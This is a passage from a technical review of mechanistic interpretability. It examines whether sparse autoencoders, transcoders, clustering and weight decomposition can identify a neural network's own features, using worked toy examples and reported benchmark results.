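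where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A patch can belong to several clusters. To keep the memberships sparse, training divides them by their sum to give proportions $q_i$ and lowers the average entropy of these proportions, $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$. Other terms favour detectors with wide margins and penalise clusters that are too small or too large.

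On the colour-and-shape data, the entropy term alone favours the composed features. With detectors for red, blue, square and circle, each picture belongs to two clusters and has an entropy of one bit. If there is instead a detector for each of the four combinations of colour and shape, each picture belongs to one cluster and has an entropy of zero. With only two detectors, splitting by colour and splitting by shape both give zero entropy, but the margin is wider for the property with the larger scale, so the more prominent property determines the split, as in k-means.

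Doumanoglou and colleagues also distinguish the direction that reads a feature from the one that writes it. Suppose that

$$x = f_1 (1, 0) + f_2 (1, 1)$$

The direction $(1, -1)$ reads the first feature, because its dot product with $x$ is $f_1$ whatever the value of $f_2$. But the network writes that feature along $(1, 0)$, 45 degrees away. So a cluster's detector may not point along a feature direction, even if it detects the feature perfectly. Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate the writing direction separately, from how activations vary with the detector's output among patches that contain the concept.

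To connect the detectors to the network's predictions, they move each patch's activation to a point where all the detectors are undecided and run the remaining layers. Training then favours detectors for which the network's own prediction becomes uncertain too. In tests on synthetic data, the whole method recovered the true pairs of reading and writing directions. But the simplest version of this uncertainty test cannot by itself separate the directions. The detectors are all undecided where

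$$W^{\mathsf T} x = b$$

with one detector $w_i$ in each column of $W$. Multiplying both sides by any invertible matrix gives different detectors with exactly the same solutions. If the original detectors are linearly independent, the activation moves to the same point, and the network's prediction is the same. The test can establish which subspace matters to the prediction, but other terms have to select the directions within it.

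Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, cluster a model's possible answers to a prompt by both meaning and mechanism. One vector, from a separate embedding model, represents an answer's meaning. Another estimates how much each internal feature active on the prompt contributed to the answer. These internal features come from transcoders, sparse networks similar to SAEs that approximate what a layer computes. K-means clusters that were compact by one measure could be poor by the other, so Cho and colleagues minimise

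$$H + \beta\big(\gamma D_e + (1 - \gamma) D_a\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, and $D_e$ and $D_a$ measure the variation within clusters in meaning and in mechanism. A larger $\beta$ gives more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of meaning. Nothing in the data determines the right values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

One experiment used 500 answers sampled from Qwen3-8B to a question about who sang a certain song. With $\gamma = 0.5$, increasing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 raised the number of clusters from three to nine. The three clusters at $\beta = 0.5$ differed in style, such as whether the answer put the song title in bold or listed the members of a band, but the artists named varied widely within each cluster.

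To test whether the clusters reflect causes of the answers, Cho and colleagues strengthened or weakened the internal features that contributed most to a typical answer in each cluster. The strength of the intervention correlated with the model's preference for that cluster's answers, at 0.20 to 0.39 depending on the settings. For clusters based on meaning alone, the correlation was between $-0.13$ and $0.05$. The information about mechanism therefore helped modestly. Cho and colleagues warn that a successful intervention does not guarantee that the features are unique. Any ambiguity in the transcoders' dictionaries also carries over to the clusters.

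### Detecting a concept and finding the network's features

The recursive k-means experiment was interpreted as showing that clustering had discovered features, where a feature is a direction associated with a property that people can interpret and that is useful to the model. Under that definition, different clusterings of the same activations could all discover features, even if their boundaries disagreed. This doesn't undermine the claim that a particular cluster detects a concept, which concerns only that cluster and can be tested on labelled examples. But claiming that the clusters are the network's own features requires a reason to prefer them to the alternatives.

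Rumbelow's largest test is good evidence for claims of the first kind. AxBench, a concept-detection benchmark, has 500 concepts, each with texts that contain it and texts that don't. For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the best region from a dictionary built without labels, then tested that region on 72 new texts. A text's score was the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean. The results are averages of the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

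| Regions in the dictionary | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 |
| 686 | 0.919 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 |

The best result, 0.937, is higher than the 0.911 of an SAE whose latents were chosen in the same way, and close to the 0.946 of probes trained on labels. It is even closer to the 0.931 of a classifier that uses only which words a text contains, so many of the concepts may be easy to recognise from vocabulary. Each score is valid evidence about the chosen regions, but the scores can't determine which division of the activations, if any, is the network's own. The five dictionaries divide the same activations into between 226 and 18,674 regions, yet four of them score within 0.022 of one another.

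Regions rarely match individual SAE latents, although both methods can detect the benchmark's concepts. Rumbelow compared the two on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by the tokens to which each unit responds most strongly. Depending on the resolution, only about 7 to 20 per cent of regions had a close counterpart among 16,384 SAE latents. Rumbelow notes that this doesn't show that either method misses the other's concepts, since a concept can correspond to several units.

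Interventions can leave the same ambiguity. In the benchmark tasks about continents, countries and languages, Shafran and colleagues obtained almost the same scores from region centres alone as from the full mixtures. A single factor analyser, which does not divide the activations into regions, also matched the mixtures. Interventions on these tasks therefore work about equally well whether they treat the information as a position among clusters or as variation along shared directions.

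Detection is enough for some purposes. Rumbelow examined 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For each version, Rumbelow looked for regions that contained its activations but none from the original model on the same text. For 17 versions, the secret word was among the four vocabulary tokens closest to the mean of one of these regions. Someone who did not know the word would still have to choose the right region. A rule that considered only the two regions with the largest excess of activations over the original model succeeded for 13 of the 21 versions.

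## Can tests show which features the network uses?

A dictionary can fit the activations well, and even come out the same on every training run, without containing the network's own feature directions. Researchers therefore also check whether people can understand the latents and whether editing them changes the network's output as expected. Some newer methods learn directions from the network's later computation or its weights, as well as from the activations.

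### Descriptions of random networks

Researchers usually score a latent's interpretability by how well a language model's description of it predicts where it activates. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score depends on anything the network has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The random weights were either the model's weights from before training or Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

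Each SAE was scored on 100 of its latents. On Pythia-6.9B, the SAEs for trained and random models scored about the same, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

Random networks can produce describable latents because they still give the same word similar activations wherever it appears. One latent in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and one in a model with noise for weights responded to "small". Such latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions are easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how narrowly each latent responded by the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to only one. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. It was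 generally lower in the random ones, where latents that responded to many tokens also tended to have poor descriptions. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, a difference that the average score does not show.

An SAE on a random network may even be right about the activations. If the inputs are sparse sums $x = Dz$, multiplying them by any weight matrix $R$ gives

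$$Rx = (RD)z$$

which has the same codes and new atoms. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve the sparse structure of text or even strengthen it, and their experiments with small networks give some support to both ideas. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent follows a describable pattern, but the pattern may come from the text. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. Run-to-run stability did distinguish the two cases for Gerasimov and colleagues, who found few stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

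### SAEs with nearly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and instead restricts what the SAE can learn. If good scores required the right directions, an SAE that could not learn directions should do much worse. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
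|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a labelled property, such as the language of a text, and chance is 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers copied the values of selected latents from one city to another. Copying from Tokyo to Paris, for example, should change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other attributes unchanged. The descriptions of latents were also almost as accurate for atoms kept near their starting values (average score 0.88) as for fully trained ones (0.90).

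The paper's main comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each measure, but no single restricted SAE matches the trained SAE on every measure. The SAE with fixed atoms comes close on probing but not on editing, while the SAE with atoms kept near their starting values does the reverse. Across several layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. On layer 19, every SAE, including the trained ones, had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.52. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 because it leaves all the other attributes alone, so this layer provides little evidence about the atoms.

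Atoms kept near their starting directions can still turn considerably towards a feature. An atom that starts perpendicular to a feature direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows such an atom to reach only 0.31. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, probing accuracy was 0.637 and the editing score was 0.681.

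Even with fixed atoms, the encoder can learn when to activate each one. Probing uses only the codes, so it doesn't test the atoms. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is also likely to contain some that correlate with a given property by chance. The paper presents its results as a criticism of these evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs. This is fair, because training usually improves the scores, but an SAE can reach similar scores with inaccurate atoms.

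### Structure that the network ignores

Activations reflect the data as well as the network's computation. Suppose a network takes two numbers as input, and all the pairs in its data lie on a complicated curve. Even if the network processes the two numbers independently, its activations still trace a version of the curve, and an SAE would use latents to represent it.

A layer with two neurons is enough to separate the features of the activations from those the network uses. Suppose the network computes the absolute value of a number $x$:

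$$h = \big(\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(-x)\big), \qquad |x| = h_1 + h_2$$

Sparse coding of $h$ returns the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If $x$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the main principal axis is $(1, -1)$, which has four times as much variance as $(1, 1)$. But the output depends only on the sum of $h$'s two coordinates, so moving $h$ along $(1, -1)$ doesn't change it. The next layer uses the direction $(1, 1)$, which is also the gradient of the output with respect to $h$, so an analyst can find it immediately by looking at that layer.

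The same problem affects factored and composed features. Sparse coding of the colour-and-shape data favours the composed features, but whether they are the network's features depends on what the next layer computes. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the next layer could compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, which detect red and squares separately. Or it could have four neurons of the form $\text{ReLU}(\pm x_1 \pm 2x_2 - 2)$, one for each combination. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$ is 2 for a red square and 0 for the other three pictures. Both networks have the same activations in the earlier layer, so a method that uses only those activations must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about at least one.

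Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty cannot fix this. The factored description is sometimes sparser. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, the factored description would use six latents and the composed description would use nine. But a network could still use the composed features because they suit its later computation.

Researchers disagree about how much these examples matter. Some argue that several levels of description can be valid. They say an analyst who knows how "red square" and "red circle" affect the output can work out the effect of red, and that it would be useful to know which concepts a network represents even if the network groups them differently. Others answer that the same defence applies to individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error, and that a decomposition is supposed to find a better division than neurons do. The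 examples prove that one layer's activations can be insufficient to identify the network's features, but they don't show how often this misleads researchers about real networks. Another reply is that researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by intervening on it.

### What an intervention proves

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top require an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation, runs the remaining layers and measures the effect. If the change is a small multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d$, an output $y$ changes by approximately

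$$\Delta y \approx \alpha\, g \cdot d$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the activation. An effect proves that the later layers respond to movement along $d$. In the absolute-value network, this test would correctly reject $(1, -1)$.

But the test also accepts directions near the right one. A direction at 45 degrees to the gradient has 71 per cent of the largest possible effect. In the network that detects red and squares separately, moving a red square's activation one unit along the true colour direction, $(1, 0)$, raises the red detector's output by 1. Moving it one unit along the composed atom $(2, 1)$ raises that output by 0.89. Random directions are a weak comparison because in 2,304 dimensions they typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the gradient, so a wrong direction can have a much larger effect than they do.

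Checking for side effects narrows the choice. The composed atom also raises the square detector by 0.45, while $(1, 0)$ leaves it unchanged. But each output gives only one equation. If a direction $d$ has the right effects on ten outputs for one input, so does $d + u$ for any $u$ perpendicular to the ten gradients. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, $u$ can vary in at least 2,294 of them. Testing more inputs reduces this freedom if their gradients point in new directions.

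Editing many latents at once is an even weaker test of any one of them, because many inaccurate atoms can add up to the right change. This may be why atoms kept near their random initial values did so well on the editing test.

Interventions can also make a network do something it never does on ordinary inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute that began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate dormant pathways. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is $1$ for one class of inputs and $-1$ for another, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always zero on ordinary inputs, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher takes the activation $(1, 0)$ and replaces its component along $(1, 1)$ with that of $(-1, 0)$. The result is $(0, -1)$, and the output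 changes because the second coordinate has changed. The researcher could wrongly conclude that $(1, 1)$ carries the class to the output, when no direction does so on ordinary inputs.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that directions found by such methods still let researchers predict and control the model. Their reply supports using the directions for control, but it does not show that the network uses them in its ordinary computation.

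### End-to-end SAEs

Researchers can also use the later layers during training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced an activation in GPT-2 with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Instead of the reconstruction error, they minimised

$$\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

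where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the next-token probabilities with the original and the reconstructed activation. The KL divergence measures the difference between them and is zero only if they are the same. The SAE therefore has no reason to represent structure that doesn't affect the predictions.

| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
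| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An ordinary SAE needed more than twice as many active latents as an end-to-end SAE to preserve GPT-2's predictions about equally well. Much of what the ordinary SAE represented therefore had little effect on the output.

However, ignoring reconstruction error creates a new ambiguity. In the absolute-value network, a single atom $d$ gives the right output if the reconstruction is

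$$\hat{h} = \frac{|x|}{d_1 + d_2}\, d$$

which works for $(1, 1)$, for $(1, 0)$ and for any other direction in which $d_1 + d_2$ is not zero. The KL term cannot choose between them. An L1 penalty favours $(1, 1)$ because it has the largest effect for its length, so the chosen atom reflects what the next layer reads and not necessarily how the earlier layer wrote the feature.

Braun and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2. SAEs trained only on the output learned different directions from different seeds. Their reconstructions also produced very different activations in later layers, so the model may have reached similar predictions by an unusual route. They therefore trained a third kind of SAE that also had to reproduce the later activations. Its directions were again similar between seeds, and it kept most of the gain in sparsity. The residual stream probably helps, because it carries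 the original activation forward, so reconstruction errors show up in later layers.

End-to-end training does not settle whether the features are factored or composed. Both dictionaries rebuild all four colour-and-shape activations exactly, so both leave the output and every later activation unchanged. The sparsity penalty again favours the composed features.

### Transcoders

A transcoder learns to imitate a part of the network, usually a feedforward block. If the block computes $m(x)$, the transcoder minimises

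$$\lVert m(x) - D\,\sigma(Wx - b) \rVert^2$$

plus a sparsity penalty. Each latent has a direction that it reads from the block's input and another that it writes to the output. Structure in the input that the block ignores no longer matters, because the transcoder does not have to reconstruct the input. But structure that passes through the block still does. If a block only rotates its input, and the data lie on a curve that the network never uses, a transcoder will divide the curve into pieces as an SAE would.

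A transcoder can also replace a factored computation with a composed one. For example, the block that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ from the colour-and-shape activations outputs $(2, 1)$ for a red square, $(2, 0)$ for a red circle, $(0, 1)$ for a blue square and $(0, 0)$ for a blue circle. A transcoder with one latent for red and one for squares copies the block exactly, with an average of one active latent per picture. A transcoder with separate latents for red squares, red circles and blue squares also copies it exactly, with an average of only 0.75. The sparser transcoder therefore misrepresents how the block computes its outputs, even though it was trained on both the block's inputs and its outputs.

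### Decomposing the weights

Transcoder latents are hard to relate to the network's weights, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, because a transcoder is a different kind of function from the block it imitates. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version of this approach, which treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. Bushnaq and colleagues build the components from simple pieces of each weight matrix:

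$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

Each piece reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces and a remainder have to add up to the network's weights, and each input should need as few pieces as possible. The output also has to stay the same when the researchers remove any of the pieces an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination.

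The last requirement makes it harder to split one feature into several. An SAE can represent a direction with two nearly identical latents, using one for some inputs and the other for the rest. But two pieces of a weight matrix that read the same direction both act whenever the activation has a component along it. If both contribute to the output, neither can be removed without changing it, so the split makes the description longer.

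*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that removes supposedly unneeded pieces at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination whose removal does the most damage. Suppose that 100 such pieces contribute to an output, half of them $+0.1$ and half $-0.1$. Removing each with probability one half typically changes the total by about 0.5, but removing all the positive ones changes it by 5.

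Researchers applied a method for decomposing a network's weights to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders under standard training objectives, and it split features less often. Its pieces were about as interpretable. The researchers also used the pieces to manually change how the model predicts words for emotions, which is evidence that the decomposition captures something about how the weights work.

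These results do not show that the pieces are the only correct ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* defines a network's mechanisms as the components that have the required properties. Bushnaq and colleagues call such components strong candidates for the true mechanisms, provided one accepts that real networks have such mechanisms.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same weights, just as many dictionaries rebuild the same activations, so the method again relies on sparsity to narrow the options. If two pieces are always needed together, sparsity does not fully determine how to divide their sum. Bushnaq and colleagues give a way to cluster pieces into larger components, which can make that division unnecessary.

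Sparsity can also choose the wrong pieces. The block that detects red and squares separately has the identity matrix as its weights. The factored pieces are the two diagonal entries, but another division is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ -0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece on the right returns a red square's activation unchanged and turns a red circle's into zero. The second does the reverse. A red square needs only one of these composed pieces but both of the factored ones. A blue circle needs none of either kind, because the block's output is zero, and the other two pictures each need one in either case. On average, a picture needs 0.75 composed pieces or 1 factored piece, so the composed pieces do better here too. They also pass every removal test on these four pictures. But a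 patch of red with no shape, $(2, 0)$, would need both composed pieces and only one factored piece, so the answer still depends on which inputs the researcher uses.

In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the method might divide the most important circuits badly, because it favors pieces that matter for only a few tokens and those circuits may be useful on many.

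### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether causal criteria leave only one explanation of a network small enough for an exhaustive search. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of an algorithm built from logic gates and a mapping from each gate to the neurons that computed it. The researchers counted two explanations as incompatible if their algorithms or mappings differed.

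In one of two searches, the researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron's activations to 0 or 1, so that its values matched the output of a logic gate applied to the neurons before it. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

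In the other search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its gates. They tested each mapping of gates to neurons with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace some neurons' activations with those from another input. A perfect mapping correctly predicts the output after every such replacement. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

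Part of the reason is that XOR has only four possible inputs. If a neuron has a different activation on each input, there are at least three places to put the cutoff between 0 and 1, and each makes the neuron a different gate. Three such neurons allow 27 combinations, although some fail later checks. Many of the 45,000 interpretations may therefore differ only in how they label a few neurons, and the total overstates the number of substantially different explanations. But the two algorithms that passed the intervention test are different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

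Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after about four gates.

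Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These tasks are still very small compared with language modelling, and the researchers accept that large models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why.

Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for every part of the network and require a causal reason for leaving a part out. The removal test of Bushnaq and colleagues is a step toward such criteria. It would reject a circuit that works only when everything else is removed, because the output must also be right when some of the other parts remain. But if a network has two pathways that can each produce the output alone, both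 could pass.

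## Can sparse autoencoders be changed so that their features are identifiable?

Researchers have tried to make the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more identifiable by changing the objective, encoder or training procedure, without using labels. Some changes exclude dictionaries that would otherwise fit equally well, and others help training reach a better fit. Even an arbitrary rule can make training runs agree. For example, if every run used the same fixed set of random atoms, all the dictionaries would be identical. But a rule helps to find the network's features only if those features satisfy it.

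### Signed codes, isometry and a multistep encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, each aimed at a different obstacle.

Nelson and colleagues first allowed negative coefficients, so that a property that varies in both directions no longer needs two opposite, highly coherent atoms. They used Zhu and colleagues' 2025 rule, which keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. This assumes that opposite directions belong to one feature, which can fail under superposition. If two unrelated features share a dimension, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$, a signed SAE can represent both with a single latent that is positive for one feature and negative for the other.

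The next change concerns overlapping atoms. It encourages an approximate restricted isometry property, the weaker version that covers only combinations of atoms that occur. This version pools the atoms active on any two inputs and requires the pooled set to be nearly perpendicular. For a set $S$ of $m$ atoms of length one, the corresponding penalty is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \ne j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

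where the sum runs over pairs of atoms in $S$. To save computation, training applies the penalty to the $2k$ latents with the largest values on a single input. The added assumption is that features which compete to explain the same inputs have nearly perpendicular directions. A network that stored French and Spanish along similar directions would violate it.

Finally, they replaced the one-pass encoder. The new encoder starts from $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats

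$$z^{(i)} = \tau_k\big(V z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big)$$

five times, where $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries in absolute value and $V$ is a learned matrix. Each latent's value can now depend on which others were active in the previous step, so the encoder can correct for overlaps between atoms. This change does not restrict the dictionary.

### When two well-fitting SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues proved that, under four main conditions, two SAEs trained on the same data must have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign.

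- Both dictionaries satisfy the approximate isometry property with a distortion $\delta$ below 1.
- For every atom, there are two inputs that share that atom and no other.
- Within each combination of active atoms, the coefficients vary in all $k$ dimensions.
- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a small distance $\epsilon$.

The proof is similar to finding a feature's direction from the line where two planes meet. Each combination of $k$ atoms spans a flat patch of activation space. If both SAEs closely fit the same varied set of activations, each patch of one SAE must nearly coincide with a patch of the other. Two patches that share exactly one atom meet along that atom's line, so the matching patches in the other SAE must meet along nearly the same line. Matching the atoms then determines the codes.

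In the most favourable case, with $\delta = 0$, matched atoms satisfy

$$\lVert d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert \le \frac{12\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta} \quad \text{provided that} \quad \epsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\pi$ is the matching, $s_i$ is a sign, and $\zeta$ measures how much the coefficients vary. For activations of length one, $\zeta$ can be at most about 1. With 40 active latents, the theorem therefore requires an error below about 0.007 on every activation. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had typical errors of around 0.4, some 60 times too large. The theorem identifies properties that favour agreement, but it does not guarantee agreement for these SAEs.

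While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the variety of coefficients was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The Lean proof covers the geometric argument. They proved separately, on paper, that the new condition ensures the varied activations this argument needs.

The conditions apply to the SAEs' latents, not to the network's features, so a wrong dictionary can satisfy them when the true one does not. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so any two inputs that share the feature for "short" also share the feature for "starts with S". The true dictionary therefore fails the condition on shared atoms. A dictionary with absorption, in which one latent represents both features of "short", can satisfy it. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs recover the true features.

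### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data only

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between codes by matching the atoms of two SAEs and dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. With 40 active latents in each SAE, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 are shared, and 0.631 means about 31.

| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Atom cosine, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
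|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, signed codes produced good dictionaries, but the one-pass encoder could not use them fully. A slower search algorithm applied to the same dictionaries reached an overlap of 0.914. With the multistep encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly. When the true directions were clustered instead of independent, all three changes together gave a lower overlap of 0.873.

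On Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap, slightly below the unmodified TopK SAE. Its codes were still numerically closer to each other, with a relative difference of 0.297 compared with 0.492 for TopK, so its large coefficients probably agreed better than its small ones. Results were similar on the vision model DINOv2, where the isometry penalty gave the highest overlap (0.585) and the multistep encoder the lowest (0.356).

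Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. But the same pattern could arise if several solutions were equally good, and the errors are too large for the theorem to rule that out. The synthetic data also suit the method unusually well, because half of the true coefficients are negative, which puts an ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of latents at a disadvantage.

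Higher agreement did not make the latents better at representing known concepts. The SAE with signed codes had the highest overlap on Pythia-160M, but it scored slightly lower than TopK on predicting labelled properties (0.906 against 0.909) and lower on removing a misleading correlation from a classifier (0.330 against 0.381). The second test sets latents to zero, which may favour TopK because zero clearly means "absent" in a code without negative values.

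### Matching latents to the frequency of features

A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents on every input, although some inputs have more features than others. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each latent is active instead. In synthetic experiments, they found that a latent learns a feature reliably when the share of inputs on which it is active, $p$, is close to the share that contain the feature, $f$. They call this neuron resonance. In $N$ dimensions, the workable range is roughly

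$$f \le p \le \min(\sqrt{f},\, N f)$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a feature present on one input in 10,000 and a layer with 50 dimensions, $p$ could lie between about 0.01 and 0.5 per cent.

The frequencies of a real network's features are unknown, so Group Bias Adaptation covers a wide range. It divides the latents into groups with different target activation rates, for example from 50 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. During training, it lowers the offset of any latent that activates more often than its target rate and raises the offset of any latent that is almost never active.

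Chen and colleagues proved that a version with a single group recovers every feature with high probability. In the simplest form of their model, the feature directions are random and Gaussian, and every input has exactly $s$ features, chosen at random and equally strong. The theorem is unusual because it covers the training process, not only the best solution. But it requires the number of latents per feature to grow at least as fast as $p^{-s}$. With $p$ at one per cent and three features per input, each feature needs a million latents, before logarithmic factors. The theorem guarantees only that each feature matches at least one latent, without identifying which one, and the other latents may match nothing.

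In practice, far fewer latents can be enough. Chen and colleagues created data with 128 features in 42 dimensions, in which half the inputs had three active features and half had 20. With 8,192 latents, their method recovered every feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with $k = 20$ but only 24.2 per cent with $k = 30$. Their method also depends on its settings, and it recovered only 3.9 per cent with an unsuitable range of target rates.

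The gain in run-to-run stability on a language model was small. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 240 of 66,000 latents (0.37 per cent) had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with about 210 (0.32 per cent) for TopK. Almost all of these matched latents were in the top tenth by peak activation. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than either method by most of the measures Chen and colleagues tried. The threshold of 0.9 is much stricter than the usual 0.7, so these percentages do not contradict the higher estimates from other models.

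A comparison on Gemma-2-2B gives better evidence that the method finds features it would otherwise miss. The method's absorption score, where lower is better, was 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the next best of seven SAEs and 0.027 for TopK. Because the score compares latents with a labelled property, it measures more than agreement between runs. But the test covers only one kind of error, and the method was no better than the other SAEs at predicting labelled properties.

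### Giving some coordinates more weight

Cui and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the errors they found in the feature values. It changes the reconstruction loss to

$$\lVert \Gamma(x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each coordinate of the activation. They derived a formula for the difference between this loss and the error in the feature values, assuming that the SAE already has the true directions. From the formula they argue for smaller weights on coordinates that mix many features. They did not prove that training with such weights leads to the true directions or to a unique solution.

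Nobody knows in advance which coordinates mix many features, so Cui and colleagues used variance as a guide, assuming that high variance indicates less mixing. On synthetic data with many active features per input, reweighting brought the codes closer to the true feature values. On Pythia-160M, it raised the average accuracy of latent descriptions across 12 layers from 76.1 to 79.8 per cent. Heap and colleagues found that scores of this kind can be just as high for networks with random weights, so the increase is weak evidence about the network's features. In a test on an image model, Cui and colleagues chose the coordinate weights with the same measure they used to score the result, and that measure relies on class labels.

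### Fixing the order of the latents

Ordered SAEs, which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, remove the harmless ambiguity in the order of the atoms by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \,\lVert x - D \Lambda_\ell z \rVert^2$$

where $\Lambda_\ell$ keeps the first $\ell$ latents and sets the rest to zero, and $p_\ell$ is the weight given to each cutoff. Early latents count in more terms of the sum, so training has a reason to put the most useful ones first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few cutoffs and leave the order within each group open.

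The theorem for ordered SAEs applies when the dictionary is already unique apart from order and scale, and the true features have an order by frequency. Under these assumptions, the ordered objective recovers that order. The theorem does not resolve ambiguity in the directions themselves.

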